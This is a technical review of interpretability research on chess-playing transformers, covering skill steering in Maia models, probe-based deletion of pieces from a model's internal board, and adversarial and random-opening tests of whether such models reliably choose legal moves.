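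They then tried to extract the better moves from the model's low-rated states. At ratings below 1200, the model chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. Amplifying internal features associated with the relevant concept raised this to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Retraining only the final output layer raised it to 82.8%. A version trained only on the model's highest-rated states reached 80.0% on the low-rated ones.

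These results are directly relevant to the half of the lost performance that Karvonen's skill vector did not restore. In the highest rating band, Maia-2 finds the best move in 89.4% of the positions. Steering closes about 38% of the gap between the lowest and highest bands, and the new output layer closes about 91%. Simple steering can therefore leave most of a model's ability unused, even when the information for a better move is present.

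The comparison has limits. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each concept, and on positions that involved other concepts these layers did worse than the original at all but the lowest ratings. The new layers recovered the right move for a known type of problem but did not make Maia-2 stronger in general. The study also used only positions in which the model already finds the best move at its highest setting. Maia-2 receives the position itself, so it can't lose track of the board during a strange opening, as Karvonen's models might have.

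A study of the newer Maia-3 suggests one reason why Karvonen's edit might fall short. Maia-3 represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors:

e(k) = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Raising the rating therefore moves the input along a straight line, much as adding a skill vector does. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He used these changes to calculate the average depth of the attention heads that affect the move. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 made this average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, in a network with eight layers. For blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, the average still became 0.2 to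 0.3 layers deeper.

So the assumed skill of the player can change which parts of a network compute the move, as well as which move it outputs. Maia-3 receives the rating before its first layer. Karvonen's best edit to the larger model starts only at layer 11 of 16, after the earlier layers have processed the game as one between weak players. If his model also uses different parts for strong and weak players, an edit that late can't change what the earlier layers computed. But a new output layer worked in Maia-2, which suggests that late changes can be enough, at least when the model starts with the correct position.

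## Removing pieces from a chess model's internal board

The skill vector changes how well a chess model plays without changing the position. Karvonen also deleted a single piece from the model's internal board, left the move list unchanged, and checked whether the model played as if the piece were gone. It usually did, but 8% of the larger model's moves were illegal on the altered board, and it isn't clear why.

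### Reading 13 states per square

Karvonen's board probe is linear, like the mine/yours probe for Othello, but it classifies each square into one of 13 states instead of three. Each state of each square, such as "my pawn on C2", has its own direction in the activations. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves, so "my" always refers to the player to move. He trained the probes on 10,000 games that the models had not seen and tested them on another 10,000.

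The best probe got 99.6% of squares right for the larger model and 99.1% for the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks got about 75%, but calling every square empty would get at least 50%, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. Accuracy on whole boards is lower than on single squares. If errors on different squares were independent, the whole board would be right in about 77% of positions for the larger model and 56% for the smaller. The true shares are probably higher, because one misplaced piece makes two squares wrong at once.

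### Deleting the piece the model wants to move

Karvonen first samples a move from the model and chooses the piece it moves as the one to remove. In his example, the move takes White's pawn from C2 to C3. He multiplies the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" by a chosen strength and subtracts the result from the activations. He also removes the pawn from a real board to determine which moves are now legal. The model still receives the original game record, and he samples five moves from it at temperature 1.0, so each move is drawn with the probability the model assigns it. He does this for 5,000 positions. The table shows the percentage of sampled moves that were legal.

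| Model | On the original board | On the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| Larger, with edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| Smaller, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| Smaller, with edit | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Without the edit, nearly all of the larger model's moves are legal on the original board, but only 40.5% are legal on the altered board, because the model keeps moving the missing C2 pawn. With the edit, the model mostly stops moving that pawn, and 92.0% of its moves are legal on the altered board. Some of these are illegal on the original board. For example, a queen on D3 can move to C2 only if the pawn is gone.

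This last kind of move is the best evidence in the table. An edit that only discouraged the model from moving the pawn would also raise the legal-move rate on the altered board, since most other moves are legal with or without the pawn, but it wouldn't lead the model to put its queen on C2. Of the larger model's moves after the edit, 92.0% are legal without the deleted piece and 85.4% are legal with it, so at least 6.6% are legal only without it. For these moves, the model seems to treat the square as empty.

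When Karvonen reran the probe after deleting the C2 pawn, that pawn had disappeared, but the other white pawns had also become less distinct. The directions for different squares may overlap, as Baldwin found for two neighbouring squares in Othello. Karvonen also tried adding the square's "empty" direction as well as subtracting the piece. This worked, but subtracting the piece alone worked best.

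### Which layer to edit

The figures in the table come from edits to several layers. For the smaller model, Karvonen also edited one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board (%) | Difference from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

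The last column compares each result with the 41.0% that the smaller model scores with no edit. An edit at layer 8 barely changes that score, and an edit at layer 1 lowers it a great deal. Single-layer edits had to be stronger than edits spread over several layers, and at layer 1 such a strong edit may corrupt the activations before the model has computed the board state. An edit at layer 5 gets within five percentage points of the multi-layer result, so most of the effect doesn't depend on repeating the edit across layers.

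In a January 2026 preprint, Davis and colleagues report a similar pattern for their 12-layer chess model. Edits had little effect before layer 3 and became less successful after layer 7, although the probe was most accurate at layers 7 and 8. Their explanation, which matches the one for Othello, is that early edits come before the model has encoded the piece and late edits come after it has used that information.

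*MetaOthello* has a cleaner example of an edit that comes too late. It uses a model trained on both standard Othello and Iago, the variant with scrambled tokens. Rotating the model's activations from the standard form into the Iago form at any of layers 1 to 7 gave nearly normal Iago predictions throughout the game. At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction, but later predictions got steadily worse. According to the paper, this is because a rotation at the last layer can only relabel the output, not redo what earlier layers computed under the other set of tokens.

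### Choosing the strength after seeing the result

To find out how well his edit could work, Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move. About 98% of the time, at least one of them produced legal moves.

This is an upper bound because the method uses the answer to choose the edit. It tries several strengths on each case and counts the best result, so some cases will pass by luck. Suppose a case that fails at the usual strength has a one-in-five chance of passing at each of ten others. It would then pass at least once 89% of the time. The method also requires knowing which moves are legal on the altered board, which would be unnecessary if the model read that board reliably.

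Karvonen also tried a rule that doesn't look at the model's moves. It picks the strength s that brings the probe's score for the deleted piece down to a fixed target t:

s = (A·P − t) / (V·P)

A is the model's activations, P is the probe's direction for the piece, V is the vector he subtracts, and t was −10. This did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than subtracting V at the same strength every time. So making the probe equally certain each time that the piece is gone does not make the model more likely to play as if it were gone.

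### Probability on legal moves

Davis and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a much larger scale, with about 498,000 edits to their own model, which reads moves in UCI format. Instead of sampling moves, they add up the probability that the model gives to legal continuations. If y_v is the probability of token v, and G_B is the set of tokens that form part of a legal move on board B, the *legal-move probability mass* is

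P(y | B) = Σ y_v, summed over all v in G_B

This measure uses the model's full output, so random sampling doesn't affect it. It is more lenient than Karvonen's test in another way, because it scores only the next token. A token in this format is usually a single square, so choosing the square of a knight that can move counts as legal even if the model would then move the knight to an illegal square.

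Without an edit, the model gives 99.7% of its probability to tokens that are legal on the original board and 41.0% to tokens that are legal on the board with the piece removed. After an edit with the linear probe, the second figure rises to 88.8%. Davis and colleagues call this an 88% success rate, but it is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked.

They also tried edits based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The autoencoder had 12,288 features for a vector of 768 numbers, with about 14 active at a time. They made deletion vectors from these features in two ways and report a success rate of 41%. The model scores 41.0% with no edit, so these edits had essentially no effect. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder learns whatever features best reconstruct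 the activations, and that these needn't correspond to pieces on squares. The small number of active features supports this explanation, because a board can have up to 32 pieces and about 14 active features can't include a separate one for each.

In a control for the linear probe result, a random vector of the same length as the probe's left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. The change in the model's moves therefore comes from the direction of the edit and not just its size. Karvonen's deletion experiment has no random-vector control.

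### How strength affects legality

The size of the edit still matters a great deal. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, over the first 25 moves of 500 games. They define the strength η by

x′ = x + η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ · u / ‖u‖

where u is the edit vector and LayerNorm is the step in which a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size. At η = 1, the edit is as long as the rescaled activations.

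At a well-chosen strength, such as 0.3, the model gave an average of 92% of its probability to legal tokens on the altered board. If the edit is too weak, the model still tries to move the deleted piece. If it is too strong, it disturbs the rest of the board. The range that works is narrow, and its centre falls over the first few moves x of a game:

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

This gives about 0.56 at move 1, 0.39 at move 2 and 0.30 from move 5 onwards. Davis and Sukthankar guess that the centre falls because each new token contributes less to the activations than the ones before it. They also guess that the range narrows because later activations contain finer detail, which a strong edit can overwrite.

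The larger experiment used a strength of 0.5 throughout, which is above the centre of this range for all but the first move. This may partly explain why it reached 88.8% rather than 92%. The 92% has a milder version of the problem with Karvonen's 98%, because Davis and Sukthankar appear to have chosen the strength using the same games on which they measured the result. But they chose it from averages over hundreds of games, so luck could affect the result much less than if they had chosen it separately for each case.

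### Do the activations depend on the route?

If a model's activations depend mainly on the position, an edit that works after one move sequence should also work after another that leads to the same position. Davis and colleagues tested whether activations depend on the position in this way, using 200,000 move sequences. They grouped sequences that ended with the same arrangement of pieces and kept groups of at least ten. They then used cosine similarity to measure whether activations within a group were more alike than activations from randomly chosen sequences.

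Activations within a group were more similar than the general average at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.70 after the last. Davis and colleagues conclude that the activations do not depend on the route.

The test can't establish that much. It shows that two routes to one position give more similar activations than two unrelated games do, which would also be true of a model that only kept a rough record of the moves. Two routes to the same position usually have the same number of moves and share most of them, in a different order. A better comparison would use pairs of games that share just as many moves but end in different positions. Complete independence from the route would also be surprising in a model of human play, because the route can contain evidence of the players' skill.

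### Odd boards and unreachable ones

Most of the altered boards are legal positions that rarely occur in human games. For example, if White's C2 pawn is missing and every other piece is on its starting square, a black knight could have captured the pawn and returned to its starting square. Deleting a chess piece is therefore quite different from erasing a disc in Othello, where discs never leave the board.

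Some of the boards are unreachable, however. The preprint by Davis and colleagues includes deletions of the black king in its breakdown by piece, and no legal game produces a board without one. They report that edits worked consistently for most pieces and squares, so missing kings don't seem to have caused a special problem. The results were weakest for black queens on White's home rank, especially on A1, though these positions are legal, if rare. Black pawns promote on that rank, and most of the unedited model's illegal moves also come right after promotions.

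In their Othello edits, Lee and colleagues require the target board to have no disconnected islands of discs and to have different legal moves from the original. This excludes some unreachable boards, but a connected board can also be unreachable. The chess experiments apply no comparable check, so their averages mix reachable and unreachable boards.

### Why some edits fail

The most obvious explanation for the remaining failures is that the edits were imprecise. The blurred pawns fit this, and so does the rise from 92% to 98% when Karvonen chose the edit strength case by case, although an unknown part of that rise is luck. If so, the model correctly derives moves from its internal board, but the edit left that board slightly different from the one Karvonen intended.

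The probe may also find a description of the board that later layers use only in part. The model could store the C2 pawn in a second form that the probe doesn't detect, and so keep moving it after the edit. This is plausible because later experiments found chess probes that read the board accurately but whose directions have little causal effect on the model's moves.

Traces of the move history could have the same effect. Davis and colleagues edit the activations at one point in the move list, so later layers can still use the unedited vectors for earlier moves and may restore the deleted piece. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how a chess transformer computes its board, which could help identify where that information comes from.

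One could separate these explanations by decoding the whole board at every layer after the edit and comparing it with each illegal move. If other squares have changed and the move is legal on the decoded board, the edit was imprecise. If the piece reappears in a later layer, the model is restoring it, and repeating the test with the earlier moves' vectors also edited would show whether they are the source. If the decoded board matches the intended edit at every layer and the model still moves the missing piece, it must be using information that the probe doesn't decode. At least at the edited layer, the decoding should use a different probe from the one that supplied the edit, because subtracting a probe's direction lowers that probe's score for the piece whether or not the model still represents it.

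Some failures may instead occur because deleting a piece that shields the king can leave the king in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The model could then represent the board correctly but choose an illegal move because it fails to account for the check. Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report how often this happens.

When the altered board is reachable, a stricter test than legality is to give the unedited model a real move list that leads to the same board and compare its probabilities with those of the edited model. An example from Davis and colleagues suggests that the two could differ. After White moves a pawn to E4 and Black replies with a pawn to D5, their model gives 75.8% of its probability to the E4 pawn, which can capture. They moved two black pawns on the internal board, so that Black appeared to have replied with a pawn to E5 instead. The E4 pawn is then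 blocked, and the edited model correctly gives it almost no probability. But it gives 76% to the D2 pawn, while human players most often move the knight from G1. Moving the D2 pawn is legal, but the edited model's probabilities don't look like those of a model given the ordinary opening.

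## Adversarial and random openings against chess models

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity had chess models play against opponents that always move legally, some of which look for moves that will provoke an illegal reply. These games test board update and move read-out together, unlike edits to a model's internal board. Every model failed in some games. A model trained on human games failed much less often than one trained on random games, which is the reverse of the Othello result. However, its failure rate rose steeply when games opened with random moves.

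### The definition of soundness

Let s be any list of legal moves from the starting position, and let W(s) be the set of legal next moves after it. The model M gives each possible next move a the probability M(a | s), and a rule m picks one of these moves, usually the most probable. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal list s where W(s) is not empty

A sound model only has to produce one legal move in each position. Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter standard to Othello that also requires the model to accept every other legal move, which means choosing a probability threshold. Balogh and Jelasity avoid that choice. They also cite theoretical results showing that no method can learn to accept exactly the valid sequences from examples alone, even for simple formal languages, but that learning to produce only valid ones is possible under reasonable assumptions.

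### The models

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each model has 12 layers, 768-dimensional vectors and 86 million parameters, and reads moves in UCI format with one token per square. They released all of them in *chess-models*, along with 24 models of another design.

Three of the datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, respectively. The other three are curated. Millionbase has 500,000 high-quality games, and the Stockfish dataset has 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength. The Lichess dataset has the same 16 million human games that Karvonen used. All six exclude games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

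The usual objective trains the model to predict the next token of the game. The distribution objective trains it to spread probability evenly over all legal continuations at every step, first over the squares that hold a movable piece and then over the squares that piece can reach. The model therefore learns that a move is legal even if no good player would choose it.

The other two objectives add joint board training to each of these. A linear probe predicts the board state from the last layer, and training adjusts the whole network to reduce both the probe's error and the model's own.

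### Five opponents

The opponent plays White and the model plays Black. To avoid repeating the same game, Balogh and Jelasity started each game with ten moves from a training game, using 1,000 different openings for each model. The model fails if it ever chooses an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that isn't over.

On each turn, the opponent plays the legal move a with the highest score f(a):

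| Opponent | Score f(a) |
|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | The highest probability the model gives to any illegal reply to a |
| Board-state oracle | The error of a linear board probe after a |
| Adversarial detours | Minus the model's probability for a |
| Random mover | A random number |
| Preferred mover | The model's probability for a |

In symbols, the illegal-move oracle uses

f(a) = max M(a′ | s a), over all a′ not in W(s a)

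It tries every legal move and checks how close each one brings the model to an error. This takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as running the model once per turn, but looks only one reply ahead. The adversarial detours come from Vafa and colleagues, who devised them for Othello. The preferred mover is close to letting the model play itself, except that it never makes an illegal move for White.

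### Results for next-move training

The model trained on 10 million random games and the one trained on Lichess games have almost the same legal-move rate on unseen games of their own kind (99.86% and 99.85%). But their results against the five opponents are very different. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model failed.

| Opponent | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
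|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 67.3 | 10.7 |
| Preferred mover | 17.2 | 28.7 |
| Adversarial detours | 51.6 | about 7 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1 | about 6 |
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2 | about 38.5 |

With 1,000 games per figure, the standard errors are at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the choice of openings can't explain these gaps.

The oracle's results are a lower bound on how often an opponent could make the models fail. A variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of using the highest one, made the Lichess model fail in 48.1% of games. An opponent that searched several moves ahead might make the models fail more often.

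The models also fail more often when they sample their moves. When the Lichess model drew each token from its four most probable ones, the original oracle's success rate rose to 65.4%, even though the oracle targets the model's single most probable error and random choices could lead the game away from it. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the oracle leads the model into whole regions where it is unreliable, rather than finding isolated mistakes.

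They also sorted the errors by type. Moving from an empty square or moving the opponent's piece clearly implies that the model's representation of the board is wrong. The most common errors for all models included choosing a piece that can't move, perhaps because the king is in check, and breaking other rules, such as jumping over a piece. These could come from updating the board incorrectly or from failing to choose a legal move given the board. Models trained on random games mostly made these errors with the king, while next-move models trained on the large curated datasets mostly made them with pawns.

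### Game length and false endings

Games against the random mover average 107 moves for the random-game model and 50 for the Lichess model, not counting the opening. The Lichess model presumably checkmates the random mover fairly quickly, while the random-game model has learned nothing about winning. Longer games give a model more chances to fail. Each model makes about half the moves, so dividing its failure rate per game by that number gives a rough rate per turn of 0.673/53, or 1.3%, for the random-game model and 0.107/25, or 0.4%, for the Lichess model. The random-game model therefore fails about three times as often as the Lichess model per turn, compared with about six times as often per game.

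Many of the models also become extremely unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest training games. The effect is strongest in models trained with the distribution objective on large datasets. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these models don't represent the board in an abstract form independent of game length.

Two less damaging explanations are possible. Every training game ended by move 150, so a perfect predictor of those games would predict that any longer game was over. The network also learns a separate vector for each position in the move list, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the limit. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the design of LLaMA, a family of language models that encodes these positions differently, and some of them could predict legal moves after move 150. But the LLaMA models failed more often overall, and their failures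 also depended strongly on the 150-move limit.

Balogh and Jelasity report separately how many games failed through an illegal move and how many through a false prediction of the end, but the two figures add up to less than the overall failure rate. For the random-game model against the random mover, they are 9.3% and 16.4%, or 25.7% in total, compared with 67.3% overall. For the Lichess model, they are 4.9% and 2.4%, or 7.3% in total, compared with 10.7% overall. Failures after move 150 probably account for the difference.

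The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is larger when games are longer. Against the illegal-move oracle, the model trained on 500,000 random games lasted 21 moves on average, and the two kinds of failure add up to 99.5%, close to the overall rate of 99.6%. Against the random mover, the Lichess model trained with the distribution objective played games of 132 moves on average, and the two kinds add up to 16.7%, while the overall rate is 91.4%. The breakdown therefore probably leaves out failures after move 150.

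If so, about 42 of the 67 percentage points for the random-game model come from games that went past the limit. Counting only the illegal moves in the breakdown, the random-game model makes one on about 0.17% of its turns and the Lichess model on about 0.19%, so the Lichess model no longer has an advantage. Both rates are close to the models' error rates on ordinary test games, 0.14% and 0.15%, so a random opponent seems to cause few additional illegal moves before move 150.

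False endings are harder to interpret for models of human play, because about 70% of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually by resignation. A model that predicts the end may therefore be predicting a resignation. This matters most in games against the preferred mover, where 21.2% of the Lichess model's games end falsely and only 3.0% contain an illegal move. But the Stockfish model, whose training games all continued to a proper finish, also falsely ended 13.6% of its games against the same opponent, so resignation can't be the whole explanation.

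The random-game model is better than the Lichess and Stockfish models at recognising a real ending. Balogh and Jelasity gave the models 10,000 games that ended in checkmate and 1,000 that ended in stalemate, and counted how often each model predicted the end after the last move and not before. The random-game model did so in 68.1% of games, the Lichess model in 31.2% and the Stockfish model in 25.1%. The Lichess model's score may be low partly because it predicts that a losing player will resign before checkmate, but this doesn't explain the Stockfish model's low score.

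### Why curated games look better than random ones

The Othello comparison had much more data from random games, but the two large chess datasets are similar in size, with about 970 million moves in the random games and 1.14 billion in the Lichess games. Longer games, false endings and the 150-move limit make the random-game chess model look worse than the Lichess model.

The two datasets of 500,000 games allow a closer comparison of random and expert play:

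| Measure (next-move training) | Random | Millionbase |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-move rate on unseen games of the same kind | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Games failed against the random mover | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| Average length of those games | 79 moves | 65 moves |
| Games that failed through an illegal move | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| Illegal moves per turn (rough calculation) | 1.5% | 2.2% |

The Millionbase model fails in fewer games overall but makes illegal moves more often. So at equal size, random games seem to prepare a chess model slightly better for random play, as the Othello results would suggest. However, the random games contain about 30% more moves in total. The difference is also small compared with the gap between the two Othello models, which is further evidence that much of that gap came from the amount of data.

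Balogh and Jelasity offer another explanation for the Lichess model's apparent soundness. A model trained on good games gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, so its moves tend to bring the game back to positions like those in its training data. It might then play legally for a long time without having learned the rules for other positions.

The distribution objective helps test this because it uses the same Lichess positions but removes the preference for good moves. On unseen human games, the model trained this way chooses an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.15% after next-move training, so it is evidently better at identifying legal moves in human positions. But against the preferred mover, 34.1% of its games contain an illegal move, compared with 3.0% for the next-move model. Allowing for game length, its error rate per turn is about eight times higher.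 Because it is not trained to favor some legal moves over others, its games probably reach positions that are rare in human play. The comparison supports Balogh and Jelasity's explanation.

Their explanation works less well for games against the random mover, because the model chooses only Black's moves and so can't keep the game close to human play. Even so, the Lichess model rarely makes illegal moves in these games. Either it must have learned something about legality that carries over to odd positions, or its own sensible moves must keep enough of the board familiar.

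### Random openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves

To take the model further from human play, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the openings from training games with random legal moves by both sides. They tested the Lichess model on 1,000 random openings of each length. The table gives the percentage of games in which it failed.

| Opponent | Training opening (10 moves) | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
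|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Preferred mover | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| Adversarial detours | about 7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| Board-state oracle | about 6 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |
| Illegal-move oracle | about 38.5 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |

The lower win rate in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* could come from imitating weak players, so the rise in failures is better evidence that the model has become less able to follow the game.

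Some of the failures might still be predicted resignations, since a random opening can leave Black with a hopeless position, and Balogh and Jelasity don't separate illegal moves from false endings in this experiment. But resignations probably don't explain most of the increase, because the preferred mover produces the most false endings after ordinary openings, yet its success rate falls after 20 random moves and ends up only six points higher after 60.

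The difference in opening length is a more serious problem for the comparison. The training openings are 10 moves long and the random ones 20 to 60, so the model must track more moves as well as stranger ones. A game that starts at move 60 is also more likely to pass move 150. Isolating the effect of randomness would require ordinary openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, and a count of the failures that occur before move 150.

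A model can fail in half its games even if its error rate per turn is fairly low. If games after 60 random moves lasted as long as those after ordinary openings, about 25 turns for the model, it would choose an illegal move on roughly 2% of its turns, compared with 0.4% after ordinary openings. An opponent that looks for these errors finds one in most games.

Yehezkel Rohekar's *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* examines whether a model's attention can indicate when it will generate illegal moves. The method uses attention to infer which parts of a move list depend on which, and gives the resulting causal structure a confidence score. Models trained on real Othello and chess games received sequences of random legal moves. They were likely to continue legally when the score was high, and when they generated illegal moves, the method also failed to find a clear structure.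 This correlation suggests that a model's failures on random play are partly predictable from its attention, though a sequence that is hard to follow might lower both the score and the legal-move rate.

### Does the model use the decoded board?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board found by a probe does not affect the model's moves, although successful edits, such as deleting a chess piece from a model's internal board, suggest that it does. Part of their evidence is that the board-state oracle is a weak opponent. It does make the probe's board less accurate, but the random-game model fails less often against it than against the random mover. Against the Lichess model, it is the weakest of the five opponents.

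Game length again changes the comparison. The random-game model's games last 44 moves on average against the board-state oracle and 107 against the random mover, with failure rates of about 2.5% and 1.3% per turn. For the next-move models trained on 500,000 and 2 million random games, the oracle causes about 1.6 and 2.4 times as many failures per turn as the random mover. Moves that confuse the probe therefore tend to confuse these models. This doesn't prove that the models use the probe's board, because an unusual position could be difficult for both, but it leaves much less reason to think they don't.

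Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the models' illegal moves follow from the probe's mistakes. If a model chooses its moves from the board that the probe decodes, its illegal moves should often be legal on that board. According to the paper's table caption, 14.4% of the illegal moves provoked by the board-state oracle were legal on the decoded board for the random-game model, and 19.3% for the Lichess model. The paper's text describes these percentages in the opposite way, but only the caption's version fits the argument. If the caption is right, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board.

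This is better evidence against the probe, though it lacks a baseline. Most illegal moves on one board are also illegal on a board that differs in a few squares, so even 14% or 19% may be far above chance. For the models trained on only 500,000 games, the share ranges from 26% to 58%, which means many of their errors match the probe's.

The probe may also miss part of what the model represents. It labels pieces as white or black instead of "mine" or "theirs", which is harder for a linear probe to read. Without joint training, it gets 97.0% of all squares right for the Lichess model, but only 91.8% of squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts hold one. Karvonen's best probe was more accurate over all squares, even though it read a smaller model trained on the same games.

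The most technical argument concerns gradients. Let x be the last-layer vector for the latest move, L_B the error of the board probe and L_NT the error of the model's next-token prediction. Balogh and Jelasity calculate

g_B = ∇ₓL_B and g_NT = ∇ₓL_NT

Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to x would increase that error fastest. If the two directions were similar, a change that made the decoded board more accurate would also improve the next-token prediction. Balogh and Jelasity averaged the cosine distance between the two directions over 10,000 games for each model. The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means the directions are at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the vector.

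We would expect this result at the last layer even if the model relies on its internal board. The failure of late edits suggests that the model has usually finished using the board by then. The gradient test doesn't examine the copy of the board in the middle layers, where edits do change the move.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions are also typically close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about ±0.036 (1/√768). So the measurements show that the gradients are not aligned, but not that the model has set aside separate parts of the vector for the two tasks. The average could also be near zero because the gradients agree in some cases and conflict in others.

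Joint board training gives the strongest evidence for Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion. It raises the probe's accuracy to almost 100% for the models trained on large datasets, but it barely changes how often they choose illegal moves in ordinary games. Against the random mover, the random-game model fails slightly more often with joint training (69.9%) than without it (67.3%). A model can therefore encode the board almost perfectly in its last layer without choosing legal moves more reliably. However, the probe reads only that layer, so training may improve the board representation only after the model has chosen its move.

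The results after random openings also complicate the claim that joint training makes no difference. After 60 random moves, the Lichess model with joint training fails less often against every opponent:

| Opponent | Next-move training (%) | With joint board training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 49.5 | 34.3 |
| Preferred mover | 35.1 | 21.7 |
| Adversarial detours | 37.4 | 29.4 |
| Board-state oracle | 24.5 | 15.4 |
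| Illegal-move oracle | 86.4 | 79.7 |

These differences are too large to come from the choice of 1,000 openings. They could still reflect chance in training, because there is only one model of each kind and the two perform about equally well against most opponents after 20 random moves. But learning to report the board may help a model keep track of long, unfamiliar games, even if it makes little difference in ordinary ones. Training the probe on a middle layer, where edits have the most effect, would test more directly whether a better internal board leads to more legal moves.

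## Chess models on unusual starting positions, rule variants and random play

A chess model may make an illegal move after a random opening because it tracked the board incorrectly or because it chose the wrong move from a correctly tracked board. Two studies each remove one of these steps. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) gives a transformer the position itself, so it only has to choose a move. *Chess-World-Model* has networks work out the position from the moves, without choosing a move themselves.

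### A model that receives the board

Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters. Its input is a FEN string, a standard line of text that lists what stands on each square, whose turn it is, the castling rights, any en passant square and two move counters. Unlike the input to the Othello models and Karvonen's chess models, it doesn't include earlier moves. The model outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and illegal moves are not excluded.

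The training positions come from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish scored each legal move in a position for 50 milliseconds, and the model learned to predict the move with the highest score. Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. Legal games can reach them, but only through pawn promotion.

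Mészáros and colleagues distinguish *rule extrapolation*, which is choosing legal moves in situations unlike any in training, from *strategy adaptation*, which is choosing good moves in those situations. They measure strategy adaptation mainly by checking whether the model's move is Stockfish's first choice or among its top few.

| Test set | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | In Stockfish's top ten (%) |
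|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
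| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The Chess960 set has 959 positions and the others have 1,000 each. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, keeping the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. Black's pieces mirror White's. All but three of the 959 positions are unreachable in ordinary chess. With every pawn on its starting square, the bishops, queen and king can't have moved, so only a rook and the knight beside it can have swapped places. The other shuffled starts drop the restrictions on bishops and king.

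The knights and rooks set is the most extreme. Each board has the two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights, with White to move.

### What the legal-move rates leave out

The Chess960 result is limited evidence that the model applies the rules to unfamiliar boards, because most of its first moves would have been legal with any arrangement of the back rank. Pawns start on their usual squares in Chess960, so pushing one is always a legal first move. Mészáros and colleagues report that the model did this in 851 of the 959 positions. It played d2d4 or c2c4 in 695 positions, while Stockfish chose one of those two moves in 267.

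The model also made 74 knight moves. That leaves 34 positions, exactly the number of illegal moves implied by its legal-move rate. If all 34 were attempts to move a back-rank piece, then 31% of the moves that depended on the shuffled pieces were illegal. The model seems to play familiar openings and to make many illegal moves when legality depends on the new arrangement.

The puzzles are a better test because a puzzle usually has only one good move, so the model can't rely on a safe pawn push. It made four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, each time by moving a pinned piece (one that shields its own king from attack). Of these puzzles, 342 had a pinned piece, so the failure rate in those puzzles was 1.2%. The rate would be higher if it counted only puzzles in which the pinned piece had a tempting move.

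The 98 illegal moves in the knights and rooks set must break simpler rules than those on pins and checks, because Black has only a king, which can't pin or check anything. For example, the model may have moved a knight onto a square occupied by another white piece, or moved a rook through a piece. Its legal moves were no better than random ones. By a rough count, these boards have 65 legal moves on average, so a random legal move would be in Stockfish's top ten about 15% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the model.

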